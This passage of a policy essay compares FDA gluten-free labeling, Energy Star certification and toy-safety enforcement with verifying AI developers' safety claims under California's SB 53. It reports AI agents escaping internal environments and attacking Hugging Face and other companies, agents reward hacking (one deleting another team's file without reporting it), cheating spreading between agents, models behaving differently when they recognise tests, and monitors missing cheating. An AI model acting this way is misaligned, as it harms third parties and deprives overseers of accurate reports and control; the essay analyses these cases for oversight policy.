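The biggest practical difference is access to the product. FDA can buy a box of cereal in a shop and test it without asking the manufacturer. OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face, so the state would have needed OpenAI's help to examine them. Even with a copy of the models, the state could not have told whether anyone was watching them in July. For that, investigators need test logs, alerts and internal messages, which are more like factory inspection records than a laboratory sample. The lawsuit may help,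 because a court can order OpenAI to hand over evidence.

Testing AI models can also be dangerous, unlike testing food for gluten. An ELISA uses up a small sample of cereal, whereas the attack on Hugging Face happened because OpenAI was testing its models. Requiring AI developers to run dangerous-capability tests could therefore increase the risk of escapes unless the requirement also set standards for containing the models.

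AI companies can sometimes withdraw a faulty product more easily than food companies can. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers from every customer at once, while a cereal maker relies on people to see the recall notice and check their cupboards. But withdrawing a model does not repair the harm it has already done. OpenAI cannot undo its agents' access to the five datasets, just as General Mills could not help people who had already eaten the contaminated cereal.

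## What happens when no reliable test exists?

A laboratory can tell whether a box of Cheerios meets the gluten-free limit, but not whether a bottle of soy sauce does, because fermentation breaks gluten into pieces that the usual test misses. In 2020 FDA wrote a second gluten-free rule that requires makers of fermented and similar foods to keep evidence of how they made the food. Many AI safety claims also can't be checked by testing the finished product.

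### How fermentation hides gluten

The sandwich ELISAs that FDA uses for most foods rely on two antibodies, one to hold the gluten to a plate and another to produce a colour that signals gluten. The protein therefore needs at least two places, called epitopes, where an antibody can attach. Fermentation cuts proteins into short chains called peptides. Hydrolysis, a reaction with water that manufacturers use to make flavourings from plant protein, does much the same. A peptide with one epitope sticks to the plate but leaves nowhere for the second antibody to attach, and a peptide with none washes away during rinsing. Neither produces any colour, so the result looks the same as for a food without gluten.

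Those peptides may still be harmful. A single harmful sequence is enough to provoke the immune response in celiac disease, according to FDA's 2020 rule, *Food Labeling; Gluten-Free Labeling of Fermented or Hydrolyzed Foods*.

A competitive ELISA, which Lee and colleagues used in their doubtful survey, needs only one epitope to detect a peptide. Peptides from the food compete with a fixed amount of gluten in the kit for the same antibodies, so more gluten in the food produces less colour. Several commenters told FDA that the best-known competitive ELISA, the R5 test, had solved the problem. FDA agreed that the test could give reproducible results but declined to rely on it.

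The main problem is calibration. To turn a colour into a ppm figure, the laboratory compares the food with a standard sample of broken-up gluten. The mix of peptides in a beer depends on time, temperature and enzymes, so it may be quite different from the mix in the standard. Nobody knows whether a milligram of peptides does as much harm as a milligram of intact gluten, which is what the 20 ppm limit refers to. The R5 antibody also doesn't recognise every harmful sequence.

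These problems have occurred with beer. Some brewers add an enzyme to prevent cloudiness, and it also cuts gluten at the points the ELISA test depends on. Several research groups used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, and found gluten peptides in such beers after ELISA kits had detected none. Close agreement between laboratories therefore does not establish that they are measuring the right thing.

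### Records instead of a test

FDA's solution was to check the food before the gluten breaks up. Since August 2021, a maker that wants to call a fermented or hydrolysed food gluten-free has had to keep records giving "adequate assurance" of three things:

- the food met the gluten-free definition, including the 20 ppm limit, before fermentation or hydrolysis;
- the maker had adequately assessed whether gluten could get in during processing;
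- if it could, the maker had taken measures to keep it out.

The maker must keep the records for at least two years after the food enters interstate commerce and let FDA inspectors read and copy them. If the records are missing, FDA treats the food as misbranded, even if it contains no gluten. The 2013 rule, by contrast, doesn't require testing, so an untested cracker can be lawful.

FDA still doesn't require a test. A company's records may be laboratory results, a supplier's certificate or notes from a visit to the supplier's factory. Food companies asked FDA to exempt ingredients such as milk, cocoa beans and vanilla, which seldom come near wheat. FDA refused because ingredients can come into contact with grain anywhere in a supply chain, but it accepts simpler records for low-risk ingredients. A yogurt maker may need much less paperwork than a company that ferments beans from a shared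 silo.

FDA treats distilled foods, such as some vinegars, differently because a test works for them. Gluten doesn't vaporise, so proper distillation leaves it behind. Laboratories can reliably detect any protein, including fragments, and a liquid without protein has no gluten. FDA therefore tests distilled foods for protein and doesn't require records. It will also drop the record-keeping requirement for fermented foods once it identifies a test that can measure their gluten.

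The Treasury Department's alcohol bureau, which regulates most beer labels, lets brewers state that they treated a barley beer to remove gluten. Brewers must add that the gluten content "cannot be verified" and that the product may contain gluten, so celiac patients can at least learn of the uncertainty. Commenters worried that drinkers would still think the beer was gluten-free. FDA did not adopt the policy, though it allows similar wording on the beers it regulates if the wording is truthful and doesn't imply that the beer is gluten-free.

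### Four bottles of soy sauce

Makers usually ferment soy sauce from soybeans and wheat. In the following example, which uses invented figures, all four sauces give the same reading on a sandwich ELISA:

| How the maker produced the sauce | Gluten before fermentation | Reading for the finished sauce | May the maker call it gluten-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans and ordinary wheat | Thousands of ppm | Below 20 ppm | No |
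| Soybeans with a supplier's certificate, on a shared line with documented cleaning | 5 ppm | Below 20 ppm | Yes |
| Soybeans that touched wheat in a silo | 60 ppm | Below 20 ppm | No |
| Soybeans, with no records | Unknown | Below 20 ppm | No |

An official can reject the sauce made with ordinary wheat by reading the ingredient list. The other three have the same ingredients, so only the records distinguish them. FDA would also accept a sauce made with wheat if the maker had processed the wheat to bring gluten below 20 ppm before fermentation.

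Records can be wrong, as the certificate for GF Blends' flour was, but someone could test that flour again. An inspector at a soy sauce factory could sample the next delivery of soybeans, but no one can check the soybeans used in the sauce already on sale.

### What the records cost

The 2020 rule costs the industry $7 million to $11 million a year, according to FDA's accompanying economic analysis, *Food Labeling; Gluten-Free Labeling of Fermented or Hydrolyzed Foods*. The central estimate is about $9 million for at most 5,000 products, or about $1,800 each. FDA assumed that three-quarters of the products already came from makers that tested ingredients and had a written plan for keeping gluten out. For the others, the largest start-up expense would be about $4,500 to prove that a test kit worked on a particular ingredient. After that, each test would cost about $17.

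The rule's cost is modest, and FDA calculated that the benefits would equal it if the rule helped 0.07 percent of celiac patients on a gluten-free diet. The benefits are much less certain than the costs. FDA guessed that 1 percent of these foods contained more than 20 ppm of gluten, which would mean that about 4,300 diagnosed patients were eating foods over that limit every day, but it admitted that nobody could verify the guess by testing.

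When FDA surveyed cereals and flours, it could estimate how often their labels were wrong by counting failures. For soy sauce, an inspector can find a careless company by reading its records, but nobody can calculate how many of the bottles on sale contain too much gluten.

### Sorting AI safety claims

AI developers make some claims that resemble a gluten-free label on crackers and others that resemble one on soy sauce. The table gives an invented example of each main kind:

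| Kind of claim | Example | Who could check it? | What would they need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate on a fixed public test | "Our model cheated in 2 percent of runs" | Any competent laboratory | The released model, the test and the settings |
| A statement about procedure | "Outside experts attacked the model for two weeks before release" | The experts themselves, an auditor or a regulator | Contracts, dated logs and interviews with staff |
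| A judgement that severe risk is low | "The model gives little real help to someone building a weapon" | Specialists, and only in part | The model without its safeguards, and the developer's full reasoning |
| A claim about internal models | "We monitor our research agents at all times" | People whom the company or a court lets in | Unreleased models, alerts and records of what the agents did |

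One document often contains several kinds of safety claim. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 part by part. The card covers internal deployment, biological and cyber threats, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A reader who confirmed the jailbreak results by experiment would learn nothing about how OpenAI uses the model internally.

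### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, on 1 December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it or taking an action without permission. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

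*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios set in 11 simulated work environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
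|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A claim such as "our agents follow instructions" is nearly useless when the rates differ by a factor of almost 80. The two Google models also have very different rates, so a label would have to refer to a particular model, not a developer.

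Even a precise cheating rate has a margin of error. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.1 percent, with an error range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, according to Faisal. If the law let developers print "low cheating" on any model below 5 percent, Opus 5.5 would qualify on its average, though its true rate might well be over the limit. The rule would have to say whether the average or the top of the range must be below 5 percent, and using the top of the range would force developers to pay for more runs.

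Averaging causes the same problem here as it did with General Mills' cereal. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and in none of the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 4 percent. A company planning to use the model for that kind of work would care only about its result in that scenario. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, which makes such problems easier to spot.

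How often an agent cheats also depends on what it has seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent cheated if they saw that the cheat had succeeded. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A low cheating rate among agents that work alone is therefore poor evidence of how often they would cheat in a large team, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

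### One correct answer or sixteen

The right measure also depends on what the user needs. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, usually report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models answer the same question correctly on every try.

The Google team wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The team asked 18 models each question six times and used the results to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in a row.

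The formula for one question is simple. If a model answers correctly *c* times out of six, its chance of being right on four tries picked from those six is:

C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

Here C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from the *c* correct ones, and C(6, 4) is 15. A model that answers correctly on five of six tries scores 83 percent for a single try but 5 ÷ 15, or 33 percent, for four in a row. Kelly and colleagues then multiplied the scores of the four variants, so a low score on one variant lowers the score for the whole family.

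The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. On average, they got 16 correct answers in a row 85.8 percent of the time, while the weakest of the 18 models did so less than 20 percent of the time. A model that is right 97 percent of the time would get 16 in a row only 61 percent of the time if its mistakes were random. The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of the families. Most of these mistakes came from questions about pictures.

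These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrong. The study also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people. Individual volunteers got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, and none answered the same question twice.

Given this result, a developer could honestly label the same model "97 percent accurate" or "gets the whole family right 86 percent of the time." The first number is fine for someone who will check each answer, but a hospital that wants to automate a task needs something closer to the second.

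Misuse calls for a different count again, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Gray Swan puts the chance that one attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons at 1.4 percent. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker who tried 50 times would succeed about half the time:

1 − 0.986⁵⁰ = 0.51

Real attempts are not independent. Some requests may never work, attackers learn from their failures, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan found safeguards were weaker under sustained pressure. Even so, a developer that advertised the 1.4 percent figure without mentioning repeated attempts would mislead its readers.

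### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell a test from ordinary use, whereas a cracker contains the same amount of gluten whether or not it is about to be tested. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers reported models that could detect when they were being tested, and the models' written reasoning sometimes included this. Anthropic investigated this behaviour on BrowseComp, a test of web research. *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) lists that work among the sources for a podcast on benchmark cheating.

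If a model cheats less when a task looks like a test, the measured cheating rate will be too low. If it performs below its ability when tested on dangerous tasks, its developer will underestimate what it can do. The developer may publish either result in good faith. Researchers can make tests more realistic and search the model's reasoning for signs that it recognized the test, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. A label based on such a test should therefore state whether the developer looked for these signs and what it found.

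Cheating can also inflate a model's test score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking problems. They passed 41.5 percent on average, but only 26.1 percent once he discarded the passes that involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Counting those passes would make a model look more dangerous than it is, so the error is less worrying in a safety claim than in an advertisement for the model's skill.

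Cheating is also hard to count. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had an AI monitor review models' reasoning and actions during its hacking tests. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases, and NIST, the US standards institute, warns of the same problem in its review. Asking the models is not a reliable substitute for monitoring. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in AISI's study cheated, and when questioned afterwards, they admitted less than half the time that it was wrong.

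Like the R5 ELISA gluten test, these AI safety tests give consistent readings but may not measure the quantity that matters. Repeating a test will narrow the margin of error, but it won't show whether the model behaves differently outside the test.

### What outsiders can test repeatedly

A defender of self-declaration could fairly reply that many AI claims are still easy to test. Anyone can rent access to a released model, run it a few thousand times and compare the result with the developer's figure. In some ways this is easier than checking food, because testers don't have to find the right lot in a shop, and one laboratory can test every leading model in the same week.

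Gray Swan's work supports this reply. In a public competition in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get 26 models to misbehave, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. By comparison, FDA's survey of gluten-free foods covered 702 samples. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks.

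Narrow claims about how often a released model does a particular thing are therefore good candidates for a gluten-free-style label. The label would need to identify the exact version of the model, as a lot number identifies a batch of food, because a developer can replace the model behind a familiar name. An old box of cereal can still be tested, but Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results because requests for it were going to its successor by the time they ran the evaluation.

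Outsiders also need the questions to repeat a test, but published questions can end up in the data used to train the next model, which may then do well from memory. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, so other laboratories can't repeat its exact measurements. Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing 112 questions and holding back 432. ELISA kits don't have this problem because food can't be trained on a test.

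### Claims about procedure

No experiment on a finished model can show whether outside experts attacked it for two weeks before release. The experts could say whether they did, if their contracts allow it. Otherwise, someone has to check dated logs, invoices and messages, much as an FDA inspector checks a soy sauce maker's records.

Some outside testers publish their own accounts, so readers rely less on the developer's word. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that a government body tested those OpenAI models and describes the conditions. A developer that falsely claimed such a test would soon be caught.

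FDA inspectors can copy a sauce maker's records, but SB 53 gives California officials no such access to a developer's logs. Complete logs could confirm a developer's claim that it spent two weeks testing a model, but if the test was poor, the reader would still learn little about the model. The supplier's certificate for soybeans is useful because it refers to a fixed limit and a test that works on soybeans.

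### The judgement that severe risk is low

A developer judges whether its model is likely to help cause a catastrophe by combining test results with assumptions about who might misuse the model, how well the safeguards will work and what else an attacker would need. When the developer concludes that this is unlikely, an outsider can reproduce some of the tests but not the whole judgement.

Even running the tests requires more than the public version of a model. If that version refuses to plan a cyberattack, the tester can't tell whether it could have planned one. AISI therefore tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which required OpenAI's cooperation. It used a cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. Engineers had designed and reviewed this one for security and had not deliberately added a way in.

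GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 12. On this evidence, OpenAI could reasonably have said "Our best model can't break into a well-defended network" when that model was GPT-5.6 Sol, but the claim would have been badly wrong about the models that followed. A bakery's test result also goes out of date when the bakery changes suppliers, but a new flour rarely changes a loaf's gluten content so drastically.

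Twelve failures are also weaker evidence of safety than they look. If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this bound is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing job candidates who may use AI, applies the formula to short runs of tests. According to the paper, five failures in a row show only that the success rate is below 45 percent, and 29 are needed to show that it is below 10 percent. For 12 failures the bound is 22 percent, so a model that failed all 12 tests could still succeed in more than one of every five attempts.

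Testing becomes impractical when successful attacks are rare. Showing that fewer than one in a thousand attempts succeed takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. Even then, the result holds only if the test attempts resemble what real attackers will do.

Developers also lack an agreed way to turn a test score into a probability of disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares approaches to calculating severe AI risk, draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and lists questions that remain open. FDA had studies in which celiac patients ate measured amounts of gluten, but no comparable studies exist for AI catastrophes, and nobody could ethically run them.

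A soy sauce maker can test before fermentation, when the test still works, but an AI developer has no comparable stage. The developer can inspect the training data or test a half-trained model, but neither directly measures how dangerous the finished model will be. Records can show that the developer worked carefully, but not how large the risk is.

The beer label is a more honest model for such claims. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy when it defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. A system card that put that admission next to its conclusion, with the evidence and main assumptions, would give readers about as much information as anyone has.

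### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all. Outsiders can't buy access to these models during that time, so they can't check even the narrow claims that would be easy to test after release. California receives confidential summaries, but the companies write them, so they aren't an independent check.

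*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Until someone disclosed those incidents, a claim about containment or monitoring would have looked the same to the public as it had before they happened.

An evaluator would have to see the internal models, the alerts they set off and the records of what they did to check such a claim. Some companies have started to give evaluators access, but Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's version of this access will lead to meaningful oversight.

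Access to a developer's records may not be enough. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, so an evaluator who read only OpenAI's alerts in July might have concluded that nothing was wrong. A soy sauce maker can at least have a laboratory test its soybeans before it signs the record, but an AI developer with weak monitoring will have gaps in its records that neither it nor an inspector can see. Raw logs of everything the agents did would be more useful to an inspector than a list of the incidents the company noticed.

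## When is punishment after the fact enough?

Under both the FDA and California rules, companies can make safety claims first and face penalties later if the claims are false. This works if companies expect a false claim to cost them more than it earns. Economists have studied when that is likely, and several US industries have tried both this approach and stricter ones.

### The price of a false label

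*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Offences become rarer when either the chance of conviction or the punishment increases.

For a false label, this reasoning gives a simple condition. Lying doesn't pay if:

p(F + R) ≥ G

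- *p* is the chance that somebody discovers the false claim and the company suffers for it.
- *F* is the penalty, including fines, damages, legal fees and the cost of a recall.
- *R* is the profit the company loses because customers stop buying.
- *G* is the extra profit from the false claim, compared with making the claim true or leaving it off.

Becker converts every kind of punishment into money. Splitting the total into *F* and *R* is useful for labels because lawmakers can raise *F*, but customers decide *R*. The condition assumes that the company cares only about its average result, so a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million is as bad as a certain loss of $10,000.

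Suppose that a small bakery saves $40,000 a year by not keeping wheat flour away from its gluten-free cookies, and a national brand saves $1 million in the same way. All the figures are invented:

| | Small bakery | National brand |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (*G*) | $40,000 | $1 million |
| Penalty (*F*) | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Lost trade (*R*) | $150,000 | $45 million |
| Lowest chance of discovery that deters | 20% | 2% |

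The brand needs much less policing because it has a reputation to lose. It is also more likely to get caught, because larger sales produce more complaints. The same enforcement could therefore keep the brand honest and have little effect on the bakery.

If the bakery's chance of discovery were only 5 percent, the penalty and lost trade would have to total $800,000 to deter it, so the penalty would have to be $650,000. Becker notes that if offenders are neutral about risk, a government can save money by catching very few and punishing them severely. But a bakery that owns $300,000 can't pay $650,000. Becker also cites evidence on seven serious crimes that offenders usually respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Bakeries may not respond the same way, but the finding is at least a reason not to rely on large fines alone.

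Most of the false gluten-free labels described so far were mistakes, and the condition for a careless company is slightly different. Suppose that an honest bakery has a 10 percent chance each year of selling a contaminated lot, and that $2,000 of testing would reduce the chance to 2 percent. With a 5 percent chance of discovery and $200,000 at stake, testing saves the bakery:

0.08 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $800

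The bakery would never lie, but it has no financial reason to test. If the chance of discovery were 20 percent, testing would save $3,200 and be worth the money.

### Thirteen minutes of revenue

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter, or $1 million every 13 minutes or so.

Revenue doesn't measure the gain from a false claim, so that comparison doesn't show that the fine is trivial. OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, and a misleading sentence in a system card might earn a company nothing. The gain, *G*, depends on what the sentence lets the company do, such as release a model before finishing a slow test.

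Suppose an early release is worth $5 million to a developer and the chance of discovery is one in four. To deter the developer, the penalty and lost business must total at least $20 million. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so lost business would have to account for the other $19 million. Alternatively, the attorney general could try to prove 20 violations. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the same false statement in a system card, a blog post and an interview counts as one violation or three.

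Other laws add to the penalty. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts have sometimes counted each person a company deceived as a violation, which would put the maximum for deceiving a million people at $2.5 billion. A court order that halted a developer's experiments for a month could cost more than any fine in SB 53. Lost trust could also be expensive, particularly if banks and hospitals stop buying.

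Together, these costs are probably enough to deter a flagrant lie about a released model, which thousands of outsiders can test. They are a much weaker deterrent to a false claim about monitoring inside the company. If such a claim has a 1 percent chance of being discovered, penalties and lost trade would have to total $500 million to offset a $5 million gain. The good-faith exemption further reduces the chance of a fine.

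An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum fine of $10 million. With a one-in-four chance of discovery and $19 million in lost trade, the higher fine would raise the expected cost of lying from $5 million to $7.25 million. Keeping the $1 million fine and doubling the chance of discovery would raise it to $10 million. Inspections might therefore deter more false claims than a larger fine would, though they cost public money.

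### Shavell's conditions

The expected penalty for a lie only has to match the profit from it to deter a company from lying. Getting a company to take enough care is harder, because the company has to expect to pay for all the harm it might do.

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability, under which the injured sue after an accident, with safety regulation, which sets requirements beforehand, as ways of controlling risk. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) identifies four factors that decide between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a suit, and how much each system costs to run. Liability works best when companies understand their own risks, can pay for the harm and expect victims to sue.

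Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns this into mathematics. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the chance of an accident, *a*(*x*). An accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises:

x + a(x)h

But the company owns only *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*, so it minimises:

x + a(x) × q × min(h, y)

The last factor is the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. For example, if *a*(*x*) is 1 ÷ (1 + *x*), with *x* and *h* in millions of dollars, the best level of care is √*h* − 1. An accident that would do $10 billion of harm justifies spending $99 million, which reduces the chance of an accident to 1 percent. A company with $100 million in assets and an even chance of facing a suit behaves as if the harm were $50 million. It spends about $6 million, which leaves the chance of an accident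 at 14 percent.

A regulator that can't see each company's risk has to set the same standard for everyone, which will be too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both generally works best. A modest standard sets a minimum, and the fear of a lawsuit pushes riskier companies above it. If companies can usually escape suits or have few assets, however, liability adds nothing and safety depends on the standard alone.

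The table applies these conditions to food and AI and adds two more, on whether anyone can undo the harm and whether the victims relied on the claim:

| Condition | Gluten-free food | The most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Does the maker know more about the risk than the regulator? | Usually, because it knows its suppliers and production lines | Yes about its own models, but perhaps not about attackers |
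| Can it pay for the harm? | Usually, for one person's illness | Not for a major catastrophe |
| Can someone trace the harm? | Often not, unless the patient kept some of the food | Sometimes, as Hugging Face did |
| Is a suit likely? | Rarely for an upset stomach | After a visible disaster, but not after an escape nobody notices |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Often, because the gut can heal on a strict diet | Not deaths or data theft |
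| Did the victims rely on the claim? | Yes, they chose the food because of its label | Often not |

Harm from mislabeled gluten-free food is hard to trace to a product and hard to sue over, so private lawsuits alone would not keep labels accurate. The system depends on the FDA and private groups being able to buy the food and test it.

The weakest part of the case for relying on after-the-fact punishment of AI developers is their ability to pay. A large developer under SB 53 may have little more than $500 million in annual revenue, while a pandemic could cost trillions. In Shavell's (2005) model, people whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause take too little care. They also do too much of the dangerous activity because others bear part of the cost. The model is about individuals, but Shavell expects many of its conclusions to hold for firms. Requiring a minimum level of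 assets could keep out poorly funded developers, but no realistic minimum would cover a pandemic.

The condition about knowledge is less clear. A developer knows how its model works and who is monitoring it, which favours leaving decisions to the developer. But a security agency may know what terrorist groups have tried and where they got stuck. In one version of Shavell's model, the regulator knows something about the harm that companies don't. A company that sincerely underestimates the harm takes too little care despite the threat of punishment, even if it could pay for all of the harm.

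After-the-fact enforcement also depends on people being able to learn from the first failure, as the manufacturer that failed FDA's survey did. An AI developer might likewise correct a weak safeguard after a minor incident, but the correction would come too late if the first serious failure killed thousands of people. Some failures are also permanent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't recall the copies.

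The people harmed by a food label are also the maker's customers. If they fall ill, they stop buying, so the harm raises *R*. The victims of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid may never have read a system card or paid the developer anything, and their losses need not reduce its sales. They may also have a weak case under laws against deception, which mainly protect people misled by a false statement. California's public-nuisance claim against OpenAI avoids that difficulty.

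Under these conditions, later punishment is a reasonable way to police a narrow claim about a released model but a poor way to police a claim that a catastrophe is unlikely. An opponent of advance checks could fairly object that a compulsory test is useful only if it is reliable, and that AI developers don't have a reliable test for catastrophic risk. Experience with appliances, toys and cars helps show which problems advance checks solve.

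### Energy Star and the gas-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a voluntary label for energy-efficient products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 1992 and later ran it with the Department of Energy (DOE). Unlike FDA, the agencies approved each product, but for the first 18 years they usually relied on the manufacturer's own figures.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested this system by inventing four companies and 20 products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that officials approved 15 of the products, rejected two and didn't respond about the other three. The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an air cleaner whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster attached. Officials approved a computer monitor in less than half an hour.

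The two rejected products were a fan and a light bulb, and the programme required independent confirmation for both. The air cleaner was also supposed to have an outside laboratory's file number, but GAO left that line blank and officials accepted an assurance by email. An outside check therefore helps only if someone confirms that it took place.

Officials told GAO that they relied on manufacturers' honesty, on competitors testing one another's products and on government tests of products already on sale. They also thought the threat of prosecution for false statements deterred fraud, although the application forms cited the wrong title of the US Code. GAO did not examine the government tests, so it showed how easily a fraudulent product could get the label but could not determine how many real products had a false one.

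EPA rarely ran those later tests. It tested no Energy Star products before 2002 and only 244 models between 2002 and 2009, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011). That is about 30 a year in a programme that covered more than 40,000 models by 2009. If EPA's tests had been the only way to get caught, the chance in any one year would have been less than one in a thousand, and the penalty and lost trade would have had to exceed 1,300 times the gain to deter a false claim. Competitors and EPA's focus on products with large sales made the actual chance of getting caught higher.

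The reform began before GAO's fake products attracted a lot of publicity. EPA's inspector general criticised the programme in 2007, and in September 2009 EPA and DOE agreed to require tests in accredited laboratories. GAO published its findings in March 2010, while the agencies were still working out the details, so the embarrassment may have sped them up. Since January 2011, an independent certification body has had to certify each new product from laboratory results before it can carry the label.

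Test results from before and after the change are hard to compare:

| Tests | Who vouched for most products? | Models tested | Models that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA tests up to 2007 | Manufacturers | 172 | 3 (2%) |
| Compact fluorescent bulbs, 2006–2007 | Manufacturers | 62 | 13 removed from the programme (21%) |
| DOE pilot begun in 2010 | Manufacturers | 239 | 24 referred to EPA (10%) |
| Tests of certified products, 2023 | Independent certifiers | 1,218 | 74 disqualified (6%) |

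The first two rows come from EPA's *Maintaining the Value of ENERGY STAR* (2007), the third from DOE (2012) and the last from EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024). The first three rows all date from the years of self-declaration, and the differences between them suggest that the choice of products matters more than the overall rate. Comparing only the first row with the last would make it look as if certification had made labels worse.

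A fairer comparison uses only the product types in DOE's pilot: refrigerators, freezers, clothes washers, dishwashers, water heaters and room air conditioners. In 2023 the certifiers tested 189 of these appliances, and EPA disqualified at most six models in the same categories, or about 3 percent, compared with 10 percent in the pilot. Chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large. The difference probably reflects some real improvement, but the appliances had also changed over 13 years, not all of DOE's referrals were final disqualifications, and some of the models EPA disqualified in 2023 had failed a test in an earlier year.

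Certification did not solve the problem with lighting. Lamps, light fittings and decorative light strings made up 11 percent of the 2023 tests but 61 percent of the disqualifications. EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* describes extra oversight for companies that sell bulbs from manufacturers with high failure rates. A certifier tests a sample before sale, but the factory can later switch to cheaper parts.

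The agencies therefore kept testing after sale and did far more of it. In many categories, certifiers must now retest at least 10 percent of models a year, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category*. EPA may choose up to half of the models for each certifier, and the certifier picks the rest at random. With a 10 percent chance of a test, the penalty and lost trade need to be only ten times the gain to deter a false claim. The increase in testing may have improved honesty as much as certification did, but the available figures can't separate the two effects.

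Certification also had a cost, and some of the manufacturers GAO interviewed in 2011 were considering putting fewer products into the programme because of it. The arrangements may soon change again, since DOE and EPA were finalising a transition plan for Energy Star in September 2026 (Freedman, 2026, *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*).

### Lead paint on toys

In the summer of 2007, companies recalled millions of toys with lead paint, which had been illegal on toys in the United States for almost 30 years. The recalled toys included Thomas & Friends wooden trains and Fisher-Price toys made for Mattel in China. The limit was clear and laboratories could easily measure lead, but the law left testing to the companies.

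Shavell's conditions explain quite well why the threat of punishment had failed. Lead damages a child's brain gradually, and by the time anyone notices, nobody can say whether the cause was a toy, old house paint or a water pipe, so few parents could have won a lawsuit. Many of the factories were in China, where American courts would have struggled to collect damages. Mattel could pay and had a valuable reputation, but a supplier several steps away had chosen the paint.

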